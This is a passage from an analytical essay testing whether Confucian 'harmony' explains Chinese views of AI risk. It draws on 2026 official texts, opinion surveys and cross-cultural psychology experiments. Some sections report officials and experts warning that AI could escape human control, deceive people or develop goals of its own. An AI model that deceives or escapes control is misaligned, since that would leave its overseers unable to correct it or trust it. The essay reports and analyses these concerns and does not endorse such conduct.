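Zhong then reviews the argument about whether AI could escape control. He cites Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, who puts the chance of a complete loss of control at 10 to 20 per cent. He also cites Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who thinks that people who fear a takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines. LeCun's view resembles the harmony explanation, which also treats rivalry as something people read into the machine. But LeCun is French, and Zhong, the party commentator, sides with those who consider the risk real.

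Zhong also blames the United States. He writes that American policy follows the market and neglects safety, and cites the break-in as proof, while European rules are so strict that they hold back innovation. His title asks who should take the blame if AI gets out of control. Zhong may be frightened, but he also had a chance to criticize the United States, and his article would read much the same if that were his only motive.

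### Five days in September

On 10 September 2026, Guangming Online carried a Global Times report that three researchers at Anthropic feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade. David Cowhig (2026) translated the report's opening in *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*. There, the reporter passes on the warning without mocking it or contrasting it with Chinese attitudes.

Three days later Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published the highest-level Chinese account so far of the security risks of AI. His essay appeared on the public account of *China Cyberspace*, a magazine that the internet regulator runs. He describes six risks, in this order:

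1. Hostile forces use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread political rumours, which threatens the political system.
2. AI makes it cheaper to find and exploit software flaws, which endangers critical infrastructure. He names two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber.
3. Foreign spies gather data with AI, and careless Chinese users leak it through foreign products.
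4. Countries with a lead in AI use export controls, industry standards and closed systems to hold others back.
5. Opaque algorithms and outdated laws disturb the way officials govern society.
6. Armies come to depend on algorithms to see, decide and strike.

The list doesn't include human extinction, as Catherine Thorbecke noted in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), or loss of control. Most of it treats AI as a tool or a weapon, and the rivals are other people. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, told the New York Times that Beijing saw AI safety "through a lens of rivalry" and not as a shared humanitarian mission, according to Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026). The most positive sentence in China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), a summary for foreign readers, is about guiding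 AI to benefit "the people and the world", which also treats AI as something useful.

Chen's silence about extinction is weak evidence that he is calm about it, because he runs an intelligence service and would be expected to write about spies, sabotage and subversion. He may not have been responding to the Americans' warnings. The Hong Kong news service etnet reported that the essay also appeared in the magazine's eighth issue of the year, so he could have written it before they spoke. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) found no sign that anyone had coordinated the timing.

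On 14 September the foreign ministry's spokesman dismissed American calls to slow AI development as "fearmongering" and part of a Cold War playbook for holding back a rival. The internet regulator published its framework with the passage on deception the same day. Two days earlier, Dario Amodei had argued for pacing AI development and also for keeping the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, because he thought a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger". A Chinese official could believe both that AI might escape control and that an American company was using that fear to keep China behind.

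The harmony explanation should work best in a case like this, where an official publicly rejects foreign alarm. If Chinese officials were calm because they saw AI as a partner, the spokesman had an obvious opportunity to say so, and the idea would have flattered China, but he talked about the Cold War instead.

### The Qiushi article of November 2026

In mid-November, Qiushi itself went further than its website had in July, publishing an article that warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence*, an English account by the blogger jacquesthibs (2026), collects the reactions, including that of Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy. He called the article's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

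Some Chinese readers take the journal's term, *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发), more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. In English, an intelligence explosion usually means AI systems building ever better AI systems, whereas a burst could be any period of very fast progress. The looser reading makes the mechanism vaguer, but the article still describes a threat to survival and an AI that could have goals of its own. Like the 2024 framework, it presents AI as a possible rival.

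It is less clear how much the article commits anyone to. The party uses Qiushi to explain its theory to its members, so a warning there carries more weight than one from a scientist in an interview. But some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and the article does not call for slowing down. The timing may also matter, because three days later Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, though the Chinese record of the meeting gave few details. A warning about a danger to all humanity may have helped prepare for that conversation, but this is only a guess.

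| Text | How AI appears | Harmony or classical language |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, September 2024 | Possible rival for control | None in the passage on loss of control |
| Safety framework, September 2025 | Possible rival after a sudden leap | None in the passage on loss of control |
| Hongqi Wengao, June 2026 | Tool of production | Harmonious coexistence in the editors' note; Marxism in the article |
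| Xi's speech, July 2026 | Something that may think and must stay under control | A classical phrase about cooperation between countries |
| Zhong Yan, July 2026 | Dangerous system without malice | Repeats Xi's phrase about countries |
| Chen's essay, September 2026 | Tool or weapon in human hands | None in the list of risks |
| Safety framework, September 2026 | System increasingly able to deceive | None reported |
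| Qiushi, November 2026 | Possible rival with its own goals | None reported |

### Alarm and calm as official framing

Both alarm and calm about AI serve official purposes, so these texts are poor evidence of what their writers privately feel. Official alarm justifies closer supervision of technology companies, makes China look responsible in international talks, and gives commentators like Zhong grounds to criticize Washington. Official calm suits a government that wants AI throughout the economy and does not want foreigners to set its pace. The same government can therefore publish a framework about machines seizing control and complain about fearmongering on the same Monday.

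The texts are better evidence of what officials expect their readers to understand. An editor who warns party members that AI may threaten human survival must assume that they can follow the idea and will not find it absurd. This refutes the strong version of the harmony explanation, in which a struggle between humans and machines is foreign to Chinese thinking, but not a weaker version, in which Chinese people understand the idea but find it less likely or less frightening than Americans do.

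The May guidelines on agents are more convincing evidence of concern than speeches because they put burdens on Chinese companies. But those burdens would make as much sense for preventing everyday failures as for preventing catastrophes. China's refusal to slow its companies down does not show that its government is calm about extinction. Trump also rejected calls to slow down, and nobody explains his position by Confucian harmony. Each government says it is afraid of falling behind the other.

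Gao Wen, a member of the national advisory committee for AI strategy, also opposes a slowdown. At a forum in Hong Kong, he said that development comes first and that regulators should not restrict AI merely because of one fear or another, the Russian site SIA reported. He made an exception for systems that could go beyond the limits of their design or change their own goals. The 2024 framework was written with those systems in mind.

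## What opinion surveys show about the Chinese public

In surveys, Chinese respondents are much more positive about AI than Americans. In 2026 the polling company Ipsos found that 83 per cent of its Chinese respondents were excited by products and services that use AI, compared with 33 per cent of Americans. In October 2025, 87 per cent of Chinese respondents told Edelman, a public relations firm, that they trusted AI, compared with 32 per cent of Americans. People who use Confucian harmony to explain why Chinese people worry less about an AI catastrophe often have figures like these in mind, but neither question was about catastrophe.

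### Excitement and trust

Ipsos surveys people online in about thirty countries and asks whether they agree with short statements, one being that products and services using AI make them excited. Most respondents probably think of a translation app or a phone camera. Someone can love her translation app and still believe that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity, but her answer wouldn't show it.

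Edelman's question is vaguer, since a person might trust AI to be accurate, to be safe or to be good for the economy. The firm questioned 5,000 people in China, the United States, Britain, Germany and Brazil. Telum Media's *AI trust higher among Chinese public than in the West* reports that trust in AI among the Chinese had risen by nine points in under two years. But Semafor's *China’s trust of AI is higher than the US’* (2025) reports that only 54 per cent of Chinese respondents embraced greater use of AI, compared with 17 per cent of Americans. At least a third of the Chinese sample therefore trusted AI without embracing more of it.

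The gap between the countries also narrows when the question is about something specific. Zilan Qian's essay in the magazine Asterisk cites a 2025 study by the University of Queensland and the accounting firm KPMG. In it, 73 per cent of Chinese respondents were willing to rely on what an AI system told them at work and to share information with it, compared with 52 per cent of Americans. That gap is 21 points, while Edelman found one of 55. The samples differ, so the wording may not explain all of the narrowing. Still, an American could easily distrust "AI" in general but be happy to let a program summarise her emails.

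### Why the share who see more benefits runs from 69 to over 85 per cent

The most quoted figure, the share of Chinese people who think AI does more good than harm, varies widely between articles. Xinhua put it at 69 per cent in September 2026, and Qian at more than 85 per cent in the same year. Three things probably explain most of the difference, and none requires a change in public opinion.

The wording differs. Ipsos asks whether products and services using AI have more benefits than *drawbacks*, while Xinhua's figure is for people who think the benefits outweigh the *risks*. A drawback may be an annoyance, such as a chatbot that misunderstands you, but risks include things that have not happened yet, so people could reasonably be less sure about them.

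Survey results also depend on whether respondents can give a neutral answer. In a 2024 survey of students at two Beijing universities, published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, 80 per cent agreed that AI would do more good than harm for society, 7.5 per cent disagreed and 12.5 per cent were neutral or uncertain. If the survey had offered no neutral option and those 12.5 per cent had split like the rest, about 91 per cent would have agreed.

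The remaining difference is in who answered, but the text published with Xinhua's video credits the 69 per cent only to "a recent survey" and gives no pollster, sample or wording. Until someone identifies the survey, the figure is weak evidence, even though it is the lowest and so might seem the most cautious.

Qian's figure is easier to trace. It comes from Stanford University's annual report on AI, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) takes its opinion data from Ipsos, so citing both Stanford and Ipsos means citing the same survey twice. According to the Stanford report, Chinese optimism rose nine points between 2022 and 2025, which would take it from 78 per cent to 87, but Ipsos's own table gives 83 per cent for 2025 and 85 for 2026. The four-point difference for 2025 matters little in itself, but it means that small changes in this series are not a sound basis for an argument.

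According to the Stanford report, the share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose by twelve points in Germany and ten in France over the same three years, compared with nine in China. All three changes are much too fast for an old philosophical tradition to be the cause, though a tradition might still explain why China started so high.

### The few questions about extinction

Very few surveys have asked Chinese people about human extinction. The best is a student survey that two researchers affiliated with Peking University ran on 18–20 April 2024. They recruited 518 students there and 510 at Tsinghua University through online forums open only to current students, and paid each a few yuan. They also borrowed questions from American polls by YouGov and the research organisation Rethink Priorities, so the Chinese and American answers can be roughly compared.

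| Question | Chinese students, 2024 | American adults |
|---|---|---|
| Could AI cause human extinction? | 17% agree, 64% disagree | 44% call it very or somewhat likely (YouGov) |
| Will AI become more intelligent than people? | 50% agree | 67% think it at least moderately likely (Rethink Priorities) |
| Should the world pause large AI systems for six months? | 35% agree | 58–61% (YouGov), 51% (Rethink Priorities) |
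| Do you worry about AI in daily life? | 49% little or not at all | 72% little or not at all (Rethink Priorities) |

The row on extinction is the best survey evidence of the belief that the harmony explanation is meant to account for. The students were much less likely than Americans to think that AI could wipe out humanity. They were also less likely to think that AI would become more intelligent than people, which may be part of the reason, since people who doubt this have little cause to fear that AI will overpower them. Tsinghua's students, who are more scientific and report knowing more about AI, were more doubtful than Peking University's that AI would surpass human intelligence.

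Other answers fit the contrast badly. The researchers asked about daily worry using a translation of Rethink Priorities' exact wording, and the Americans worried less than the students. A fifth of the students chose a neutral answer, which may account for some of the difference. When the students ranked possible causes of human extinction, they put misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with ours) last, below nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. Rethink Priorities' American respondents also put AI last. When the students chose the most worrying risk from AI, they picked surveillance most often and existential risk second most often.

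The American figures also depend heavily on wording. Rethink Priorities got lower estimates of extinction risk than YouGov when it asked about the next ten or fifty years. So the 27-point gap in the table partly reflects the difference between agreeing that something could happen and rating how likely it is. The table also compares a selected group of young people with a cross-section of adults. The two countries probably do differ, but these data can't show by how much.

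Yi Zeng's research group, the Center for Long-term AI, surveyed young and middle-aged Chinese students and scholars in AI about "strong AI", which covers both human-level AI and superintelligence. Of these, 76 per cent thought it was achievable, but most did not expect it before 2050. It is unsurprising that people are calm about a danger they expect to be a generation away. In a survey on the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in AI development, 27 per cent of Chinese respondents supported a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and nearly 6 per cent wanted to pause all research on large models. Together, about a third supported some kind of pause, close to the share among the students a year later. When the group asked whether ethics, safety and governance rules should be mandatory for every large model used in social services, 91 per cent said yes.

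All of these answers are now old. The students replied more than two years before the Hugging Face break-in, and a new survey might find more worry.

### The comparison with other countries

If Confucian heritage explains Chinese views on AI, other societies that share it should resemble China, and countries such as Brazil and Indonesia should not. A fair test requires asking both groups the same question at the same time. Ipsos came close in its 2022 round, when it asked about 19,500 adults in 28 countries whether AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks. It interviewed them in late 2021, before ChatGPT existed, which helps because their answers depend less on experience with a particular chatbot.

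| Country | Long history of Confucian education | Agree that AI has more benefits than drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| China | Yes | 78% |
| Saudi Arabia | No | 76% |
| India | No | 71% |
| Peru | No | 70% |
| South Korea | Yes | 62% |
| Brazil | No | 57% |
| Japan | Yes | 42% |
| United States | No | 35% |
| France | No | 31% |

Saudi Arabia, India and Peru were all closer to China than South Korea was, and Japan was 36 points below China. Ipsos did not include Taiwan, Singapore or Indonesia in that round, but Indonesia joined later, and its figure in 2024 was 80 per cent against China's 83. Semafor's *Trust in AI higher for China, Brazil residents than for Americans* (2025) reports a similar pattern in Edelman's poll, in which Brazilians, like the Chinese, were far more open to using AI than people in the three richer countries. A long Confucian history is evidently not necessary for optimism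 about AI, and Japan's result suggests that it is not enough either.

South Korea scored above every Western country in the table, and even Japan scored above the United States and France, which could be cited in support of the harmony explanation. The data are consistent with the Confucian tradition adding a few points to a country's score, alongside other influences. But this is a much smaller claim than the one commentators make, and other causes would still have to account for most of the gap between China and the United States.

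Defenders of the harmony explanation could also object that optimism about products is the wrong measure, because their explanation is about seeing AI as a partner. S&P Global (2026) has figures closer to this, from a survey that asked AI users in China, India and South Korea what they used AI for.

| Use of AI | China | South Korea | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companionship | about 25% | about 25% | about 25% |
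| Creating images and videos | 31% | 21% | 52% |
| Writing and testing code | 16% | 13% | 39% |

China and South Korea are similar in their use of AI for coding and, to a lesser extent, for images, with India far ahead of both. The three countries do not differ in their use of AI for companionship, where Confucian ideas about relationships should make a difference if they make one anywhere. Using an app for company is not quite the same as believing that AI is a partner of humanity, but the result is still some evidence against the view that Confucian societies are especially ready to befriend machines.

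### Government, growth and daily use

Optimism about AI seems most clearly linked to lower national income. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert et al., 2026), a 37-country report from the Pew Research Center, found concern about AI to be especially widespread in high-income countries. The Ipsos table shows much the same pattern, apart from Saudi Arabia.

The speed of growth may matter as much as the level of income. Qian notes that China had no high-speed railway in 2003 and 50,000 kilometres of it in 2025, and many people went from cash to paying by phone without ever owning a bank card. For someone who has lived through this, new technology has mostly meant a better life. The same reasoning fits South Korea, which became rich within living memory, and Japan, whose economy has been sluggish since the 1990s. This explanation would need a proper statistical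 test before anyone relied on it.

Trust in government is another possible explanation. Edelman found that 86 per cent of Chinese respondents trusted their government to do what is right, against 39 per cent of Americans. A 22-year-old business student in Beijing, who was calm about AI, told a reporter that people had made the technology to serve humanity and that the state was entirely capable of managing its risks. The student survey also fits this explanation. In it, 80 per cent thought AI would do more good than harm, yet 85 per cent wanted the Chinese government to regulate it. The researchers observe that in other countries, people who are optimistic about AI tend to want less regulation.

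Frequent use of AI may also shape Chinese views of it. A Morgan Stanley survey found that 80 per cent of Chinese respondents used AI at least once a week, compared with 54 per cent of Americans. KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, reports that 93 per cent of Chinese employees used AI intentionally at work and that 76 per cent had seen gains in efficiency, quality and innovation. Poe Zhao, who writes a newsletter on Chinese technology, thinks most Chinese people first encounter AI as a cheap product and only later as a subject of debate, and so judge it by what it does for them. This is plausible, but people who like a technology also use it more. Citigroup found that usage and trust reinforced each other among heavy users in China, which makes it hard to know which came first.

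The kind of work people do may also affect their views of AI, since manual workers have less reason than office workers to feel threatened by a chatbot. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* roughly estimates that 72 per cent of Chinese workers have jobs that require their physical presence, such as building, cooking or delivering parcels, compared with 47 per cent in the United States.

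China scores high on nearly all of these factors, so comparing it with a few other countries cannot show which ones matter. A survey within China that asked the same people about all of them could separate their effects better. For now, the other explanations have some data behind them, unlike the harmony explanation.

### The last bus

Zilan Qian doubts that the polls measure optimism. Her argument begins with the reform of China's state firms in the 1990s. The government's slogan was to reduce headcount and increase efficiency, and more than 24 million state-sector workers had lost their jobs by the end of 1999. In the north-eastern province of Liaoning, state firms were laying off nearly 1,700 people a day. Many of these workers had also relied on their employers for housing, health care and their children's schooling, so they lost far more than a wage, while factories in the south were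 making other people rich.

The anthropologist Xiang Biao gave the name "last bus" to the attitude that grew out of this. People came to believe that change was unstoppable and that those who missed their chance would be left behind for good, with nobody to help them. Those who failed got the blame for it. In Qian's account the same fear has attached itself to one new thing after another:

- Around 2000 it was English, which tens of thousands of people practised by shouting phrases together in stadiums.
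- In the late 2010s it was programming, and students crowded into computer science degrees just before the jobs began to dry up.
- In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic courses on AI.
- In 2026 retirees and housewives queued outside technology companies to have engineers install OpenClaw, an AI agent, on their phones, despite several state warnings about its security.

People who say that AI has more benefits than drawbacks may mean that AI is wonderful, or that it is coming anyway and they had better learn to use it. Qian argues that most survey questions cannot separate these two attitudes, and that one person may well feel both. She cites a result in which 95 per cent of respondents were willing to accept AI while 49 per cent believed it would replace jobs. She also distinguishes between AI being good for the country and being good for oneself. The economist Nie Huihua compared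 the layoffs to surgery without which the patient would have died, and a worker who accepted that view could approve of the layoffs even though he had lost his own job.

If Qian is right, Chinese enthusiasm comes from history about thirty years old and has little to do with harmony. The last bus is close to the opposite of harmony, since everyone is competing for a seat. Her case rests more on history and anecdote than on measurement, and she accepts that some of the enthusiasm is real, particularly among those who did well out of the 1990s. It does suggest a testable prediction that people in the north-east, where the layoffs were worst, should be more anxious about AI than people in the southern provinces that boomed, even where both groups rate its benefits equally highly.

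One survey result closely fits her argument. In August 2026 China News Service reported on a study by the technology company Tencent and Fudan University in which 62 per cent of respondents feared being replaced by people who understood AI better than they did. Fewer feared being replaced by AI itself. People who see their rivals as colleagues who have learned to use AI can both welcome the technology and dread it.

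### Worry among young people and workers

Young Chinese people are especially uneasy about AI and work. ChinaTalk reports that in a 2025 People's Daily survey, 71.6 per cent of young respondents were concerned about good jobs and the impact of AI, making this their second-largest worry after the cost of housing and living. In September 2025, Tencent's research arm surveyed more than 3,000 Chinese internet users and found that the younger they were, the more anxious they were about their occupations. Nearly 80 per cent feared that AI would make their skills less valuable. Youth unemployment is close to 17 per cent, and families have spent heavily on degrees that were supposed to lead to office work, the kind of work today's AI does best.

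Older workers worry too. The Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business in Beijing surveyed about 11,800 professionals in 2025, and 85.5 per cent said they might lose their jobs to AI within three years, according to The Star's *Sink or swim* (2026). Because the statement said only "might", a cautious person could agree with it without expecting to lose their job. Citigroup's respondents mostly believed AI would replace many jobs but were divided over whether it would replace their own.

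These worries count against the broader view that Chinese society is at ease with AI, but they have little to do with extinction, so they do not refute the claim that Chinese people fear a catastrophe less. They also coexist with optimism in the same age groups, since Edelman found that both young and old Chinese people were open to AI. We can therefore infer little from a high optimism score about how much someone worries, even about a danger as familiar as unemployment. We should be able to infer even less about their worry over a superintelligence, which most respondents have probably never been asked to think about.

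### Who answers, and how freely

Most of these surveys are conducted online. Ipsos warns that its Chinese sample is more urban, better educated and richer than the population as a whole, and about a third of Chinese people live in the countryside. The people these surveys miss may be less interested in AI rather than more afraid of it. A student who did fieldwork in Guizhou, a poor province with many data centres, told ChinaTalk that local people were mostly apathetic and usually said the centres made no difference to ordinary people like them. Such apathy would lower scores for excitement without raising scores for fear.

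Self-censorship is harder to deal with. The government made the spread of AI a national priority in August 2025, so asking people whether they trust AI is partly asking whether they support a government policy, and some respondents will give the answer that seems safe. This problem is worst for the figure on trust in government, which the main rival to the harmony explanation depends on. The large commercial polls ask directly, but researchers can reduce the problem by giving people a list of statements and asking only how many they agree with, so that nobody can tell which ones an individual chose.

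Some evidence suggests that Chinese respondents do not always give politically safe answers. The students in Beijing were paid through WeChat, a messaging app whose accounts are tied to real identities, so they might have been expected to avoid sensitive topics. Yet they named surveillance as the most worrying risk from AI, with more than a quarter putting it first. If they were willing to say this, they were probably also willing to say that AI might kill everyone, which is much less critical of the government. Their low figure for extinction may therefore reflect their views fairly accurately. The finding that 85 per cent wanted the government to regulate AI is harder to interpret, because the researchers found no Chinese survey that asked whether the government should regulate anything else. Without a comparison, there is no way to tell whether 85 per cent is high.

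The most serious gap is that none of these surveys asked people whether Confucian ideas lead them to see AI as a partner, or whether harmony means anything to them when they think about machines. Nor did any of them measure respondents' attachment to Confucian values and compare it with their fear of catastrophe. Psychologists have come closer, with experiments on how Chinese people want to relate to AI and whether they will accept it as a companion.

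## What experiments find about treating AI as a partner

Cultural psychologists study how the assumptions people grow up with shape their thoughts and feelings, and many distinguish two models of the self. In the independent model, a person is a separate individual who acts on the world to suit her own goals. In the interdependent model, her ties to other people and her surroundings are part of who she is, and she adjusts to them. The interdependent model closely resembles the relational view of persons. Experiments that use it can therefore test whether that view leads people to see AI as a partner, provided the researchers measure whether participants hold the model instead of assuming that Chinese participants do.

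### Control or connection

*How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports two online surveys of Chinese people, European Americans and African Americans. In the first, 373 people chose among pictures of a person and an environment joined by arrows of different sizes to show how they would ideally like the two to influence each other. A score of 1 meant that the environment strongly influences the person, and 7 meant the reverse. European Americans averaged 4.47, African Americans 4.20 and Chinese respondents 3.62. Chinese respondents leaned towards the environment having more influence, but all three averages were within half a point of the scale's midpoint.

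The second survey had new participants: 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese. Each read about one of six imaginary AI systems, such as one that runs a household, monitors endangered species or spots errors on an assembly line. They then rated from 1 to 5 how important it was for people to control what the AI did, and to feel connected to it.

| Group | Importance of control | Importance of connection |
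|---|---|---|
| European Americans | 4.21 | 2.61 |
| African Americans | 4.08 | 3.13 |
| Chinese | 3.72 | 3.81 |

The Chinese respondents wanted control over AI and connection with it about equally, so it would be too simple to say that Americans want control and the Chinese want connection. Ge and colleagues point out that the Chinese average still reflects a wish to control AI. The groups also differed much less over control than over connection, with group membership accounting for 5 per cent of the variation in answers about control and 17 per cent about connection.

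Participants also picked the description closer to their ideal AI from each of nine pairs. Each answer counted as 1 or 2, so the published averages can be converted into the percentage who chose the more active or lifelike option.

| The ideal AI... | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| has feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| has autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
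| needs care from people as well as giving it | 17% | 31% | 59% |
| deals with people on terms made by the AI | 20% | 20% | 52% |

These are the best available figures for the claim that Chinese people are open to AI as a partner. The last row is startling because an AI that sets its own terms is much of what people fear about loss of control. But the respondents were imagining a household manager or a factory inspector, and describing what they would ideally like.

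The samples were small and not well matched. The Chinese respondents were on average about nine years younger than the European Americans, and 70 per cent of them were men, compared with 46 per cent of the European Americans. About a third of the Chinese recruits failed the attention checks, compared with a tenth of the European Americans. The differences in stated preferences remained when Ge and colleagues controlled for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI, and when they included the people who had failed the checks. The researchers do not know whether these preferences predict how people treat real systems.

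### How much of a gap a value explains

Researchers can test whether a value explains a gap between two countries by measuring that value in every participant and running a mediation analysis, which estimates how much the gap shrinks when they compare people who hold the value equally strongly.

Suppose that Chinese participants average 6 out of 10 on wanting an AI friend and Americans average 4, a gap of 2 points. The researchers also score everyone on how relational their view of themselves is, and find the following:

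1. Chinese participants average 2 points higher than Americans on the relational scale.
2. Within each country, people who are 1 point higher on that scale want an AI friend half a point more.
3. The relational difference therefore accounts for 2 × 0.5 = 1 point of the gap. Between a Chinese and an American participant with the *same* relational score, the expected gap is only 1 point.

The relational view explains half of the 2-point gap between the countries, and something else must explain the rest. If people who held that view had been no keener on AI friends than others in their own country, the gap would still be 2 points, and the view would explain none of it, however much the countries differed in how common the view was.

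Ge and colleagues ran a mediation analysis to test whether wanting connection, and caring less about control, explained why Chinese respondents preferred a more active and lifelike AI. They estimate that these two attitudes account for about 44 per cent of that gap, with connection accounting for most of this. But this only shows that one attitude to AI goes with another. The analysis could not include the relational self, because the researchers measured it only in the first survey, on different people. We therefore don't know whether the Chinese respondents who wanted connection were the ones with the most relational view of themselves. Ge and colleagues have good evidence that the groups differ, but they inferred the cause.

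### Seeing a mind in the machine

Researchers at a Canadian university measured participants' attitudes and another possible cause of them, the tendency to anthropomorphise, or to see human qualities such as thoughts and feelings in something that isn't human.

In the first study, 675 students of East Asian or European descent read a short text conversation. Roughly half were told that one of the speakers was a chatbot, while the others believed that both were human. All then read that one human speaker had felt a strong emotional connection and could imagine a lasting friendship. Students of both backgrounds approved more of the friendship between humans, but the gap was smaller among those of East Asian descent. Within that group, students born outside Canada expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot a little more than those born there, which suggests that upbringing matters as well as ancestry.

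After registering their predictions, the researchers surveyed 984 adults in China, Japan and the United States. Chinese participants expected to enjoy chatting with a chatbot less than with a friend but more than with a stranger, whereas Americans preferred the stranger. Chinese and Japanese participants also saw more humanity in technology than Americans did, which accounted for part of the gap in how much they expected to enjoy the chatbot. This remained true after the researchers controlled for how much advanced technology people encountered in daily life, although they measured that with a single question.

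This test partly supports anthropomorphism as a cause of the gap. The support had been weaker among the students, where the full measure of anthropomorphism did not reliably explain the gap. One question about whether robots are conscious did reliably explain some of it, but only about a tenth, and the researchers picked out that question afterwards.

Seeing a mind in a chatbot is different from valuing harmony. The researchers took their idea from Shinto animism, which finds spirits in objects, and from the Buddhist teaching that even mountains and rivers can attain Buddhahood. They did not measure Confucian values. *Different models of anthropomorphism across cultures and ontological limits in current frameworks* also starts from the proposal that an animist history leads Koreans and Japanese to credit robots with a mental life. In *How Human-like Behavior of Service Robot Affects Social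 Distance*, Chinese participants found a service robot more humanlike and warmer than Americans did, though no more competent. The paper offers Chinese animism as the explanation, but bases this on earlier research, not on anything the participants said about their beliefs.

Mediation analysis also cannot show which attitude came first. Someone may enjoy chatbots because she sees a mind in them, or see a mind in them because she enjoys their company. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) followed people over 21 days and found that those who most wanted social connection at the start were more likely to see the chatbot as human, while lonelier people were not. In that study, the desire for connection came first. If the same is true across countries, the Canadian analysis may have the order partly backwards, and its researchers accept that liking chatbots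 and anthropomorphising them could reinforce each other.

### Confucian values, mentioned and measured

Studies of Chinese users often mention harmony when explaining their results, but harmony is hard to measure. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* suggests that socially anxious Chinese students may trust chatbots because chatbots don't judge them. Chinese culture values harmony and *mianzi* (face, or social standing) highly, which may make these students especially afraid of what others think. The researchers call this speculation, since they did not measure the cultural factors. If they are right, harmony pushes people towards AI by creating a social pressure that they want a rest from. A student who confides in a chatbot to avoid losing face has not necessarily accepted it into a harmonious order of beings.

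*AI overuse in education extending the technology acceptance model* treats Confucian values as a moderator, a factor that strengthens or weakens the link between two others. The paper is about AI writing tools, and it argues that a Confucian judges a technology by whether it contributes to harmony and the common welfare. A writing tool is good if it helps a teacher carry out her duties. By the same reasoning, a technology that threatened harmony would be bad, so strong Confucian values could make someone *more* critical of a dangerous AI.

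The largest study to measure values directly, Flanders and Nungsari's *Conditional Values* (2026), does not include mainland China or South Korea. The preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, used answers from 40,960 people in 24 World Values Survey samples, including those from Japan, Taiwan and Singapore. Among respondents who called AI either good or bad for humanity, 57 per cent said good.

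They grouped 192 other questions into eleven themes, such as trust in institutions, support for redistribution and personal choice in family life. None of the themes is harmony, and the closest to a Confucian one measures how far people distance themselves from religious authority and from inherited family and moral obligations. In one fairly secular group, people who distanced themselves more thought better of AI. Among people who trusted institutions and joined civic organisations, there were signs of the opposite. A strong sense of family duty therefore does not seem to affect opinion of AI in the same way everywhere.

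The best predictor was the belief that science and technology make the world better. People who held it tended to think that AI was good for humanity, and it was among the leading predictors in every sample. Flanders and Nungsari also sorted respondents into eleven groups by their values, leaving out the AI question. The groups had very different outlooks on life, but the share with a favourable view of AI ranged only from 49 to 62 per cent. A Confucian value might have a larger effect in mainland China, but the effect would have to be unusually large to produce gaps like those between China and the United States in opinion polls.

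### From a warm chatbot to a safe superintelligence

The World Values Survey question is about humanity as a whole, so it is more relevant to catastrophe than questions about chatting with AI. But someone who expects AI to put millions out of work would also call AI bad for humanity. None of these studies asked the same people both whether they want AI as a partner and how much they worry about extinction or permanent loss of control.

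Ge and colleagues come close to making the harmony argument in psychological terms. They suggest that where people think of the self as independent, machines that blur the line between humans and objects raise fears that the machines will dominate. But they suggest this in their introduction, with popular films as evidence, and did not ask their participants about danger.

The researchers' questions could not distinguish people who want a warm AI because they trust it from people who want one because they are afraid. Chunsong Gan, who dreads self-aware robots and wants them to feel affection for family, could have chosen an AI with feelings, and the researchers could not have known that he was afraid.

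*Robots are friends as well as foes* (2021) comes closest to measuring whether people see AI as a partner or a rival. It varied a robot's mental abilities and asked American and Chinese participants how much they saw it as an "ally" and how much as an "enemy". The study focused on ambivalence, which *Robocalypse?* defines as holding positive and negative views of the same thing at once. Robots with greater mental abilities made people more ambivalent, and Americans were more ambivalent than Chinese participants.

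The harmony explanation predicts that Chinese people would see the robot as an ally. Less ambivalence is compatible with this, but also with other attitudes. A person who rates a robot 6 out of 7 as an ally and 1 as an enemy is not ambivalent, but neither is someone who gives the opposite ratings, or who gives both a 1 because robots don't interest him. The effect of mental ability is a reason to be cautious about generalising from chatbots. If people's feelings become more mixed as a robot's mind becomes more capable, their affection for a simple companion may be a poor guide to how they would feel about a superintelligence.

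Defenders of the harmony explanation can reply that someone who is ready to connect with AI will bring that attitude to every question about it, including how risky it is. *AI Eyes on the Road* (2025), which compares opinions of traffic surveillance in China, Europe and the United States, gives them some support. People in the three places saw conventional surveillance as equally risky, but Chinese participants thought AI surveillance was less risky, more capable and more acceptable than the others did.

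This helps the defenders in two ways. The Chinese participants rated the AI as more capable, so their calm did not come from thinking it was weak. If they had simply trusted the authorities who run the cameras, they should have been calmer about the conventional ones too. But many things apart from harmony could make Chinese people more relaxed about AI in particular, including daily use of it. Participants everywhere also rated surveillance that publicly shames people as the riskiest kind, so the Chinese participants were not equally calm about all traffic surveillance. A traffic camera that misreads a number plate is a problem for one driver, who can appeal, so being calm about such cameras does not show that the same person would be calm about a system that nobody could switch off.

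Researchers could test the defenders' argument within China by checking whether, among people who use AI equally often, those who most want a connection with it worry least about losing control of it.

### Japan, Korea and African Americans

Critics also doubt that East Asians share one attitude for Confucianism to explain. In the Canadian researchers' second study, Japanese participants felt more unnerved by the conversation than Americans did, whether it was with a chatbot or a person. Japanese and American participants rated the friendship with a chatbot lower than the one between humans by about the same amount, while Chinese participants rated the two almost the same. An older comparison found that Americans viewed robots more favorably than the Japanese did.

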